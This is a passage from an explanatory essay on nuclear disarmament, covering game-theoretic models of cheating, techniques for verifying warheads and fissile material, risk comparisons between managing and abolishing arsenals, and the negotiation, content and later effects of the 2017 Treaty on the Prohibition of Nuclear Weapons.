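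None of the conditions concerning North Korea, Iran and Israel is met in 2026, so on Perkovich and Acton's reasoning abolition is further away than when they wrote. Schell could reply that this is the result of waiting. Obama's speech in Prague was hardly a test of Schell's alternative, since Obama set no date and no nuclear-armed state made a plan to disarm. In another reply published by the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist Scott Sagan praised the study's work on verification, but thought that its focus on the last stage of disarmament distracted readers from what the nuclear-weapon states had already promised in Article VI.

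### When cheating pays

A simple game makes the disagreement more precise. Two rivals, A and B, have agreed to disarm, and each can either comply or secretly keep some weapons. Each cell lists the outcome's value to A, then its value to B. The values are illustrative, and *x* is the value of being the only country with weapons.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 0, *x* |
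| **A cheats** | *x*, 0 | 2, 2 |

If *x* is 3, disarming is a coordination problem. Neither country gains by cheating an honest partner, because 4 is better than 3. But a country that expects to be cheated should cheat as well, because 2 is better than 0. Suppose A thinks B will comply with probability *p*. Complying is worth 4*p* to A on average, and cheating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so complying is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two governments that both want a disarmed world could therefore stay armed because they doubt each other.

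If *x* is 5, cheating is the better choice whatever the other side does, so trust does not help. Inspectors can change this. Suppose they find hidden weapons in time with probability *q*, after which both countries rearm and get 2 each. Cheating against a country that complies then yields 5 − 3*q* on average, which is less than the 4 from complying once *q* is above one-third. The country that complies gets 2*q* on average instead of 0 if the other cheats. With an 80 percent chance of detection, A should comply even if it thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that B will.

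In these terms, Schelling feared that *x* would jump in a crisis, when a handful of bombs might decide a war. Schell expected the ability to rebuild weapons to keep *x* low. Glaser argues that close friendship would lower *x* but also shrink the gap between 4 and 2, leaving less to gain from disarming.

The game also assumes that both governments prefer mutual disarmament to mutual armament, and some may not. Pakistan has weaker conventional forces than India and might feel safer if both have nuclear weapons than if neither does. To disarm, a government in that position would need limits on its neighbour's army or a dependable promise of protection, as well as better inspections.

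### Counting and confirming warheads

Inspectors' chances of catching a cheater would depend on how well they could obtain a full declaration of warheads, confirm that the declared objects are real warheads, follow them through dismantlement, and search for anything left out. The 2017 prohibition treaty leaves the methods to an authority that its parties are to designate.

Governments have resisted declaring every warhead because a list of locations would help an enemy plan an attack. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a "warhead passport" that would let a country declare its warheads without revealing their locations.

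The United States and Russia already track their warheads in national databases. Under a proposed scheme, each country would send the other a coded record whenever one of its warheads was moved, maintained or dismantled. The recipient could not read the record, and the sender could no longer change it. Each record would be linked to the previous one for the same warhead, so nobody could rewrite the warhead's history later. It would also come with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the proof could show that a warhead has not been to a forbidden site without revealing where it has been. From time to time, the other side would choose some records for the owner to reveal. The codes combine American and Russian standards and stay secure as long as either standard does. The developers showed a prototype to the State Department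 in 2023.

The passport can track only the warheads that the owner has entered in the database. Perry argues that keeping false records would be dangerous for the owner, which could lose track of its own weapons, and that foreign intelligence might spot the inconsistencies. These are good reasons not to falsify thousands of entries, but they offer less reassurance that a government did not leave out twenty warheads at the start.

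Inspectors would next have to check that a sealed container holds a real warhead, because a government could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep the weapons. They cannot simply look inside, since the design is secret and might help others build a bomb. One solution is an information barrier, a machine that measures the object's radiation, analyses the result internally and shows only whether the object passes. The difficulty is trust. The owner may fear that the machine secretly records the measurements, and the inspectors may fear that the owner has rigged it to pass everything. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested a method that avoids recording the secret at all. It works rather like laying a photograph over its own negative:

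1. The inspectors choose a warhead from a deployed missile, where the owner has no reason to keep a dummy. This becomes the reference.
2. The owner, working in private, prepares several sets of detectors, in which neutrons leave bubbles that people can count. Each set already holds the negative of the picture that a genuine warhead would produce.
3. The inspectors choose the angle and the energy of the neutron beam. They then decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including the reference.
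4. The beam passes through each object and adds its picture to the negative.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If the object is genuine, the picture and the negative cancel out, and apart from random noise every detector has the count it would have had with nothing in the way.

An owner who brings a fake can prepare a negative to match it, but cannot control which object the inspectors will pair it with. Suppose there are ten objects, the reference and nine fakes, and the test misses a mismatch one time in ten. The owner then has at most a 19 percent chance of escaping detection (1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10). A second independent round reduces this to less than 4 percent. Cheating may also reveal some of the owner's secret if the picture and the negative fail to cancel.

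Philippe and colleagues tried the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, using one angle, one beam energy and seven detectors. They could tell whether an arrangement of cubes was identical to the reference or differed significantly from it. They did not test a warhead or any bomb material. A real inspection would also need a reference warhead that everyone accepted as genuine.

Once inspectors have confirmed a warhead, they must make sure nobody swaps it before it is dismantled. They would put tags and seals on the container, watch the entrances of the dismantling plant and check what comes out. Britain and Norway rehearsed such an inspection in 2009 using a mock weapon containing a radioactive source, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts.

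The plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads would still exist, and governments have become less willing to get rid of them. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. France intends to make new weapons, as necessary, with material from those it retired in the 1990s. Unless this material is destroyed or guarded by inspectors, dismantling a warhead mainly delays its owner in building another.

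### Searching for hidden material

Undeclared weapons are the hardest problem for verification, because inspectors would have to prove that none exist. Schelling pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, or could be hidden at the bottom of a well, where the water would block its radiation. He thought a responsible government would hide some in case others had done the same, and that only fear of a whistle-blower might stop it.

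Inspectors can approach the problem indirectly by working out how much material a country ever made, subtracting what it has used, and comparing the result with what it declares. The answer is only as good as the records. At the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's unit for planning inspections is the "significant quantity", which for this material is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. A small error in the accounts is therefore worth a great many weapons:

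- 1 percent of 1,240 tonnes is 12.4 tonnes, or 12,400 kilograms.
- 12,400 kilograms divided by 25 is 496.

Most of the stock is at least 90 percent uranium-235, and allowing for the less enriched remainder lowers the number of bombs to about 450. Either figure exceeds the arsenal of any country except Russia, the United States and China. A bomb can also be made with less than 25 kilograms. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that 25 kilograms is the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded", including manufacturing losses. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms, while the IAEA uses 8.

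The real uncertainty is well above 1 percent. Frieß and colleagues put Russia's weapons uranium at 672 tonnes, give or take 120. That margin of 120 tonnes is more than 4,000 significant quantities. They put France's at about 25 tonnes, but mention a 2014 analysis of its old enrichment plant that suggested 4 to 12 tonnes. These are outsiders' estimates, and inspectors with access to the plants and their records could do much better. Even so, the physicist Steve Fetter estimated in the 1990s that governments would be uncertain about their own past production by around 5 percent.

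Inspectors can also lose track of nuclear material they once monitored. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for nearly ten significant quantities. By March 2026, after two rounds of American and Israeli attacks, the material was no longer under safeguards.

No inspection system could guarantee that all hidden fissile material had been found, although a gap in the accounts does not mean that anyone has hidden any. A few kilograms in a well would still have to be made into a weapon, and the people who hid them would have to keep quiet for decades. Inspections could reduce the size of a hidden stock and make it riskier to turn into weapons. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage a few secret weapons could do, and therefore on whether other countries could respond to them.

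### Comparing the risks of managing and ending

Managing nuclear weapons has its own danger, which builds up over time. If the chance of a nuclear war in any year is *p*, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one war in that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to 40 years, with annual risks chosen only for illustration.

| Path | Annual risk | Chance of nuclear war in 40 years |
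|---|---|---|
| Managing the weapons as now | 1% | 33% |
| Managing them better | 0.5% | 18% |
| Abolition with a calm transition | 1% for 10 years, then 0.1% | 12% |
| Abolition with a dangerous transition | 2% for 10 years, then 0.1% | 21% |
| Abolition leading to a nervous world | 1% for 10 years, then 0.5% | 22% |

On these figures, abolition is the safest path if the transition goes calmly and disarmament lasts. If the transition doubles the annual risk for ten years, abolition is still safer than carrying on as now but slightly less safe than better management. It would match better management if the transition risk were about 1.7 percent a year. Abolition does better over longer periods because the added risk comes early and the benefit continues, so even with the doubled risk it overtakes better management after about 48 years. The last row represents Schelling's objection that a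 disarmed world may be only as safe as a well-managed armed one, in which case governments would gain nothing by going through the transition.

Nobody knows the true annual risk of nuclear war. Schelling (2005), in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, recalled that the novelist C. P. Snow had declared in 1960 that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" without drastic disarmament. Snow was wrong, but the decades since without nuclear war don't prove that the risk is low. At a steady risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without a second nuclear war would have been about 44 percent. At 5 percent, it would have been under 2 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates, but it does little to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent.

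The formula also treats all nuclear wars as equally bad. A war that began in a world without nuclear weapons would probably involve a few hastily built bombs, while one that began today could involve thousands of warheads. This is an argument for abolition, but also for Glaser's small arsenals, which would provide much of the same benefit.

Most of the risk on either route to a safe zero falls in the first ten years, so much depends on how governments disarm. The length of the transition matters as well as its annual risk. Global Zero's first plan allowed about twenty years. Twenty years at an annual risk of 2 percent, followed by twenty at 0.1 percent, gives a total risk of 35 percent, slightly higher than if disarmament never started. Shortening the first period to five years and extending the second to thirty-five reduces the total to 13 percent. But a faster transition helps only if hurrying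 does not make each year more dangerous. A Brookings chapter (2016) that presents a sceptic's case for disarmament takes a similar view, that an abolition treaty might improve stability if governments carried it out properly but could be hazardous otherwise.

Some measures that sound cautious could make disarmament more dangerous. Many disarmament advocates want governments to store warheads away from their missiles, so that nobody can launch in haste. Schelling warned that this gives an attacker more ways to disable the same weapon, by hitting the missile, the store or the road between them. If inspectors monitor the store, its location is also known. His objection is strongest where a country keeps many warheads in a few places, and it matters more as arsenals shrink. Submarines hidden at sea avoid the problem, but they keep their weapons ready to use.

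On the way to zero, countries could pause for a long time with a few dozen or a few hundred well-protected warheads each. A country that hid twenty more would then gain little, and inspectors would have time to compare declarations with what they found. Governments could decide about the last weapons later, with better evidence than anyone has now. The pause might become permanent, which Glaser would welcome but Schell would not.

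Accounting for warheads and plutonium would need to begin long before abolition, while arsenals are still large enough for a mistake to be harmless. But governments are now disclosing less about their warheads, and China has not reported its civilian plutonium since its declaration for 2016.

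## How the 2017 prohibition treaty was made and what it says

On 7 July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The plan was for countries without nuclear weapons to outlaw them first, whether or not the nuclear-armed states agreed, and pursue elimination afterwards. Every attempt at abolition described so far had depended on those states.

Nuclear-armed states could not block the prohibition treaty, but it could not require them to disarm unless they joined. Mukhatzhanova (2017) writes in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* that the negotiators expected no immediate reductions and wanted to make it harder for governments to keep relying on nuclear weapons.

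### From the 2010 conference to the Humanitarian Pledge

Potter's *Disarmament Diplomacy and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2017) traces the treaty to a little-noticed phrase in the final document of the 2010 NPT review conference. The parties expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons" and recalled that all states must obey the laws of war at all times. All the parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, accepted this wording. A few weeks earlier, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes those laws and runs relief operations in wars, had warned diplomats in Geneva that nobody had the means to help the survivors of a nuclear attack.

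The new language widened the debate because any government could ask what a nuclear explosion would do to its hospitals, harvests and climate, while only a few could speak with authority about warhead numbers and the balance of forces. Norway held a conference on these questions in Oslo in March 2013, which 127 governments attended. Mexico held the second in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 governments, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet*. Austria hosted the third in Vienna that December, with 158. India and Pakistan went to all three, and the United States and Britain went only to Vienna.

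Support also grew quickly in the UN. According to *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Ritchie, Borrie and Caughley, 2017), 34 countries supported a joint statement on the humanitarian dangers of nuclear weapons in October 2012, and 155 supported a similar one two years later.

At Vienna, 44 countries called for a ban. Austria then issued a pledge in its own name so that it did not have to negotiate the wording with the other governments. In the text it read out, Austria (2014) pledged to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" and to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" them. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but there was no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons, a gap the International Court of Justice had noted in 1996. Austria invited other countries to join, and the text became the Humanitarian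 Pledge in May 2015. By late August, 114 countries supported it.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition founded in Melbourne in 2007, organised public support. According to the Acronym Institute (2017), a disarmament group that favoured the treaty, the coalition mobilised campaigners in a hundred countries. They worked closely with sympathetic diplomats and with survivors such as Setsuko Thurlow, who was a schoolgirl in Hiroshima when it was bombed. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

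### The landmine and cluster-munition treaties

Campaigners had already used this strategy against two conventional weapons. In the 1990s, talks that required consensus produced only restrictions on anti-personnel landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban separately, which they finished in 1997. Norway began a similar process in 2007 for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that can kill civilians years after a war, and governments agreed on a ban the following year. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

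Both campaigns based their case on the harm to civilians, and both treaties could enter into force without ratification by any particular country. The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications and the cluster-munition treaty 30. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had needed only 22, but these had to include the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. By 2017, Ritchie and colleagues report, the landmine treaty had 162 parties and the cluster-munition treaty 102. The TPNW required 50 ratifications, and it too did not require any particular country to ratify.

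A commentary published by SLMK (2019), a Swedish doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, defends the TPNW by comparing it to the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. It argues that those treaties have been very successful even though the biggest users of the weapons did not negotiate them. This is a good answer to the claim that a ban is pointless without the main owners. But many of the countries that wrote the earlier treaties, including Britain and France, destroyed their own stockpiles, while no country at the 2017 talks owned nuclear weapons.

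Governments also cared less about keeping landmines, because armies had other ways to defend a border and nobody expected mines to prevent an attack on a capital city. Even so, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty since December 2025 because they fear Russia. Their departure suggests that governments can abandon a ban when they feel directly threatened, and nuclear-armed states usually justify their weapons by citing such threats.

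### How supporters got round the consensus rule

Supporters of a ban could not have negotiated it in the usual forums. The Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, had negotiated nothing for two decades, and the 2015 NPT review conference had just failed. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority or two-thirds of the votes to make a decision, and in December 2015 it set up a working group open to every country. The group met in Geneva between February and August 2016. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, but many American allies did.

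The group's report, the UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016), describes the main options. Some countries wanted a comprehensive convention with a timetable and inspections for destroying every weapon, but its technical rules would have been hard to write without the nuclear-armed states. Twenty-four countries preferred a "progressive approach", which would have continued with measures such as the test ban until arsenals reached a very low "minimization point", and only then considered a treaty for a world without nuclear weapons. The majority favoured a treaty containing only prohibitions. They accepted that this was an "interim or partial step", but chose it because negotiations could start and the treaty could enter into force without universal support.

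On the working group's last day, a switch from consensus to voting helped supporters of a ban get a stronger text. While delegates were still seeking consensus, opponents had persuaded them to replace a reference to "majority support" for a ban with "widespread support". According to *OEWG recommends the General Assembly ban nuclear weapons in 2017* (Acheson, 2016), a campaigner's account, Australia then unexpectedly demanded a vote on the report. Guatemala responded with an amendment that made the group itself recommend negotiations, whereas the draft had only recorded that others recommended them. The amendment passed by 62 votes to 27, with 8 abstentions, and the report by 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions.

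Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then proposed a resolution to open negotiations in 2017. France, Russia, Britain and the United States lobbied hard against it, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*. On 27 October 2016 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 23 December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions.

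Among the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against the resolution in the UN General Assembly, while China, India and Pakistan abstained and North Korea did not vote. Norway, which had hosted the first humanitarian conference, was among the NATO members that voted no.

The resolution placed the negotiations under the General Assembly's rules of procedure. Delegates would try to reach consensus but could vote if they failed, so the process was, in Acheson's words, "open to all, blockable by none". Supporters of the ban expected the nuclear-armed states to ignore a treaty adopted in this way, at least at first, but thought it would still be useful.

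### Four weeks of negotiations

The talks opened in New York on 27 March 2017 with 115 countries present. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador, presided. After a week of general discussion, she wrote a first draft and circulated it on 22 May. Delegates returned on 15 June for three more weeks. Whyte Gómez invited comments but did the drafting herself, producing new versions on 27 June and 3 July. To save time, delegates discussed different groups of articles in parallel, and small delegations complained that they could not follow every meeting.

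Some experts called the result a "shotgun treaty". World Politics Review's *Why the New Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is So Polarizing* explains that the core group of countries wanted to finish in 2017, while it still had political momentum. Whyte Gómez therefore left out proposals that divided her supporters. For example, Cuba and Iran wanted to ban the financing of nuclear weapons and their transit through other countries, but Brazil and Mexico objected.

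On 7 July Whyte Gómez initially announced that the treaty had been adopted by consensus, according to PassBlue's *At the UN, a New Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Is Adopted* (2017). The Netherlands then asked for a vote, which was 122 in favour, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining.

The Netherlands was the only NATO member at the conference, and it attended partly because its parliament wanted it to. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that the Netherlands voted no because it believed the treaty conflicted with its NATO duties, contained provisions that nobody could verify, and might weaken the NPT. Singapore abstained because the conference had not accepted its proposals.

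### What the treaty prohibits

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) forbids its parties, "under any circumstances", to:

- develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons
- transfer them to anyone, or receive them or control over them
- use them or threaten to use them
- help, encourage or induce anyone to do any of these things, or seek such help
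- allow anyone to station nuclear weapons on their territory

The NPT already bars most countries from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. The 2017 treaty mainly adds bans on threatening to use them, hosting another country's weapons, and helping others do anything the treaty prohibits. These bans affect countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. A country that hosts American bombs could join, but it would have to declare them within 30 days and then have them removed.

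The ban on helping or encouraging others is harder to interpret. Ritchie and colleagues set out two readings for a NATO member that wants to join the treaty. On the broad reading, the country could take no part in the activities of an alliance committed to nuclear deterrence. On the narrow one, it would only have to stop activities that deliberately enable nuclear threats or use, and could otherwise remain a normal ally. NATO's founding treaty doesn't mention nuclear weapons, which supports the narrow reading. Negotiators disagreed about whether the ban covers military preparations, transit and financing, so each party may have to decide for itself.

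Article 3 deals with safeguards, which are the IAEA's inspections and monitoring of civil nuclear material. A party that has never had nuclear weapons must keep whatever safeguards it already has. If it has none, it must start negotiating within 180 days of joining for a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the basic type that the NPT also requires.

### Two routes for a nuclear-armed state

Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can eliminate its weapons before or after it joins.

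| | Destroy, then join | Join, then destroy |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Eliminate the weapons and the programme that made them | Take all weapons off operational status immediately |
| Plan | None required | Submit a binding plan with deadlines within 60 days |
| Verification | An international authority checks that the elimination is irreversible and reports to the parties | The authority negotiates the plan and verifies the elimination, and the parties approve the plan |
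| Safeguards | Begin negotiations within 180 days of joining, and have an agreement in force within 18 months of joining | Begin negotiations by the time the plan is complete, and have an agreement in force within 18 months of starting |

South Africa had followed the first route, disarming before it joined the NPT in 1991. The second route lets a government commit itself before it has finished disarming. The treaty left the deadline for destruction to the parties' first meeting, and ICAN puts it at up to ten years. On either route, safeguards must be able to detect undeclared nuclear activities as well as track declared material, a stricter standard than the minimum in Article 3.

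Neither route links one country's disarmament to another's. India, for instance, could join and submit a plan while Pakistan kept its whole arsenal. A government that built its weapons because of a rival would be unlikely to do this. The parties could add protocols for countries that want to disarm together, but the rivals would first have to negotiate the terms.

### Victims, amendments and withdrawal

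Articles 6 and 7 are modelled on the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. Each party must help people under its jurisdiction who have suffered from the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other parties must contribute if they are able to. A party that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to assist the countries it affected. This applies only to parties, so the United States, which has not joined the treaty, has no such duty towards the Marshall Islands.

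The TPNW is easier to amend than the NPT, whose five nuclear-weapon states can each block a change. Two-thirds of the TPNW's parties can adopt an amendment, and a nuclear-armed state that joined could not veto it. The amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties have ratified it, but only for those that have ratified.

Withdrawal caused the last major dispute. The draft allowed a party to leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", wording taken from earlier arms control treaties. On 5 July South Africa and Palestine led an attempt to delete it. Acheson's (2017) *And the text goes to translation* gives the objection that no national interest could justify acquiring weapons whose use would be a humanitarian catastrophe. Had it been deleted, a country wishing to leave would have had to show that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, which is difficult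 to prove under the general law of treaties.

Most speakers supported deleting the withdrawal clause, but Algeria, Egypt, Iran, Sweden and a few others wanted to keep it. The majority gave way to avoid endangering the treaty two days before the deadline. The final text requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, compared with three in an earlier draft and in the NPT. A country that is fighting a war when the notice period ends remains bound until it stops fighting.

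### How a ban is meant to create stigma

Supporters of the treaty hope it will do to nuclear weapons what earlier bans did to landmines and chemical weapons, which many governments came to regard as shameful to own. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments and campaigners draw attention to what nuclear weapons do to people and away from what they contribute to deterrence.
2. A treaty then prohibits the weapons for everyone, so that owning them is wrong for the United States as well as for North Korea.
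3. Its parties refuse to host the weapons or help with them, and encourage others to refuse.
4. Voters, parliaments and allies put pressure on governments that still rely on nuclear weapons and make them justify doing so.
5. Eventually these governments find the weapons more of a burden than an advantage, and negotiate their elimination.

The working group's report described this as a shift from reducing the role of nuclear weapons to stigmatising them. George Perkovich writes that proponents expect international pressure to make nuclear-armed states "conform to the new global norm".

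The treaty's supporters could complete the first two steps without anyone's permission. The fourth depends on people in other countries, and it should work best in democracies. In an early example, the Dutch parliament got its government to attend the talks, though the government still voted against the treaty. Campaigners have much less influence in Russia, China or North Korea. Ritchie and colleagues note that supporters of a ban had directed most of their efforts and criticism at the United States, Britain, France and NATO.

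Opponents fear this imbalance. In a joint statement on the day of the vote, the American, British and French governments predicted that the treaty would not eliminate a single weapon. According to SIPRI, the United States has also argued that the treaty could undermine the credibility of extended deterrence by delegitimising nuclear weapons. Both claims could be true if the stigma influenced America's allies but not its rivals.

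The fifth step is the most doubtful. Public disapproval can make a government hide or play down its nuclear weapons without persuading it to give them up, especially if its leaders believe that the country's survival depends on them. William Perry, who co-wrote the 2007 article, acknowledged that the treaty could not eliminate existing weapons but welcomed it as an important step towards "delegitimizing nuclear war as an acceptable risk".

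### Criticisms of the drafting

Some of the strongest criticism has come from safeguards experts who support disarmament. A comprehensive safeguards agreement mainly covers the nuclear material a country declares. The Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, gives inspectors more information and access so they can also look for undeclared activities. Sweden and Switzerland wanted the treaty to make the protocol compulsory, but Brazil, which had not accepted it, objected.

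John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, called the outcome a "safeguards debacle". He pointed out that the same governments had agreed at NPT conferences that disarmament would require the protocol everywhere, as NTI's *New Article on the Impact of the Nuclear Weapon Prohibition Treaty* reports. A later paper published by NTI (2021) adds that building a bomb could be more tempting after abolition, when even a minor country might hope to become a superpower. Schelling had a similar worry about a disarmed world.

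The drafters replied that the treaty did not lower any standard. Giorgou (2020) reports in *Safeguards provisions in the treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons* that several governments argued a compulsory protocol would have exceeded the conference's mandate. She also notes that the treaty goes slightly further than the NPT, because a party that already has the protocol must keep it. The drafters were right about the law, but the treaty still requires only the weaker inspections in countries that never accepted the protocol. That would remain true in a world without nuclear weapons unless the parties amended the treaty.

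A second complaint is that the treaty bans nuclear weapons without explaining how to confirm that they are gone. Article 4 refers only to a "competent international authority" that the parties will designate. Supporters had expected this criticism, and the resolution that opened the talks stated that governments would need further measures for the verifiable destruction of the weapons. The countries negotiating the treaty knew little about how warheads are built or dismantled, and every nuclear-armed state might have rejected a detailed system designed without it. Leaving the question open was probably sensible, but the treaty therefore does nothing about hidden warheads or missing plutonium.

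The treaty also does not define "nuclear weapon." Sweden voted for it anyway, but mentioned the omission when it announced in July 2019 that it would not sign, according to AFP's *Sweden says not signing UN nuclear treaty* (2019).

The most political objection is that the treaty competes with the NPT. Article 18 preserves a party's duties under its existing agreements only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty", which could be read as placing the new treaty above the NPT. In practice a country can easily comply with both, since the NPT doesn't require any country to own nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's for protection. The drafters also called the NPT the "cornerstone" of disarmament and non-proliferation in the preamble, and they regard a ban as one of the measures that the NPT's Article VI calls for.

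Perkovich describes a broader fear among sceptics that the ban will draw attention and effort away from the system that has kept most countries from building the bomb. Ritchie and colleagues expected nuclear-armed states to blame the ban for divisions within the NPT, and the ban's supporters to see it as a result of those divisions. The timing favours the supporters' view, because the NPT's parties had been quarrelling over disarmament since at least 1995.

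## What the prohibition treaty has changed without the nuclear-armed states

Nine years after 122 countries adopted the TPNW, no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined it. The negotiators had expected the nuclear-armed states to stay out at first and hoped to influence them through investors, voters and allies. There is now some evidence on each group.

### How the nuclear-armed states responded

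On the day of the vote, the American, British and French governments said they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party" to the treaty, which in their view ignored the threats that made deterrence necessary. In October 2018 Russia and China joined them in a statement by all five of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states. The five argued that the treaty contradicted the NPT and might undermine it, and they urged countries considering joining to think about the effect on international security. In 2017, and again in December 2020, a few weeks before the treaty took effect, NATO's governing council rejected it as inconsistent with the alliance's policy of deterrence.

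The United States took the treaty seriously in private, even though it could not eliminate "a single nuclear weapon." Before the UN vote of October 2016, Washington warned its NATO allies in writing that a ban could interfere with joint nuclear planning and the hosting of American weapons, even if the United States never joined. Four years later, when the treaty was close to the 50 ratifications it needed, the American government told countries that had already ratified, in a letter obtained by the Associated Press, that they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw. None withdrew, and the fiftieth ratification came the same month.

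The five also deny that the treaty could ever bind them. A treaty normally binds only the countries that join it, but it can help to form customary law, the unwritten rules that apply to all countries once most follow them and regard them as binding. A country that objects from the start and keeps objecting is generally exempt, which is one reason these governments keep saying that the treaty contributes nothing to customary law. Their case is strong because the International Court of Justice found in 1996 that continued reliance on deterrence was holding back any customary ban on using nuclear weapons, and that reliance has since grown. The treaty can therefore affect the nuclear-armed states only through politics.

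### Who has joined

Reports from late 2026 put the number of participating countries at either 100 or 101. The total combines parties, which must obey the treaty, with signatories that have not ratified it and for now must only avoid defeating its purpose. In a newsletter previewing the treaty's first review conference, the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) counted 75 parties and 25 signatories on 6 September, for a total of 100. Seventy of the parties had signed and ratified, and five had acceded without signing first. When the conference opened on 30 November, there were still 75 parties but 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), so one more country had evidently signed that autumn.

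Growth in the treaty's membership has slowed. The first 50 parties joined in about three years and the next 25 in six. The treaty still has 47 fewer parties than it had votes for adoption in 2017. At roughly the same age, the cluster-munition treaty had 102 parties and the landmine treaty had about 150.

Most of the 75 parties gave up little by joining. They had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and many belong to regional treaties that keep the weapons out of Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific, South-East Asia and Central Asia. The parties also include South Africa, which once had its own bombs, and Kazakhstan, which sent the Soviet warheads on its territory back to Russia in the 1990s. Kazakhstan joined although it belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, and two other parties, the Philippines and Thailand, have defence ties with the United States. Having a nuclear-armed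 ally therefore does not rule out membership, but none of these countries plans its defence around an ally's nuclear weapons as Germany and Japan do.

### Banks and pension funds

In the United States, Britain and France, private companies build much of the nuclear arsenal, and campaigners have urged investors to avoid them. Their best early example was ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of the largest in Europe. In January 2018, six months after the vote in New York to adopt the treaty, ABP announced that it would stop investing in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level.

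Other funds had made the same decision without a treaty. In the mid-2000s, more than a decade before the ban, Norway's oil fund excluded several companies for making parts of nuclear weapons. An investor that sold its shares in such companies after 2017 may have been responding to the treaty, to its own members or to a campaign that would have continued without it.

The financing of nuclear-weapon producers has changed little overall. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and ICAN regularly count the banks, insurers and funds that finance them. They found 287 in *Untenable Investments* (2024) and 260 in *At Great Cost* (2025), but the value of the shares and bonds these institutions held rose from about $477 billion to about $514 billion. Most of the institutions that exclude these producers are European, while the biggest holdings belong to American fund managers that own shares in nearly every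 large company. The total also rises whenever defence share prices do. There is no sign that any producer has had trouble raising money.

European regulators have since given investors a reason to treat nuclear weapons differently from other banned weapons. In 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the list of weapons excluded under certain sustainable-investment rules to landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons, all of which most EU members have banned by treaty. Only three EU members, Austria, Ireland and Malta, are known to have joined the TPNW. A cautious bank seems to treat a weapon as illegal when its own government has outlawed it, but not when only other countries have banned it by treaty.

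### Allied governments that came and then stayed away

Countries outside the treaty may attend its meetings as observers. They can speak but not vote, and they take on no obligations. Four NATO members, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, observed the first meeting of the parties in Vienna in June 2022. Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined the alliance, also attended. Belgium, Germany and Norway returned in late 2023, but no NATO member attended the third meeting in March 2025.

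Norway's reversal is the most striking, since the humanitarian conferences began in Oslo. Teige (2026) reports in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* that Norway was absent again when the review conference opened in November 2026, although it could have joined the discussions of nuclear harm while still opposing the treaty.

The NATO observers attended one meeting four months after Russia invaded Ukraine and another nearly two years after, so the invasion alone cannot explain why they left. By March 2025, however, European governments also had reason to doubt that Donald Trump would defend them. Governments seeking firmer nuclear promises would have found it awkward to attend a meeting that condemned such promises. The treaty itself had not changed, so the observers' attendance seems to have depended on how safe they felt, as one would expect if the stigma was too weak to outweigh a serious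 threat.

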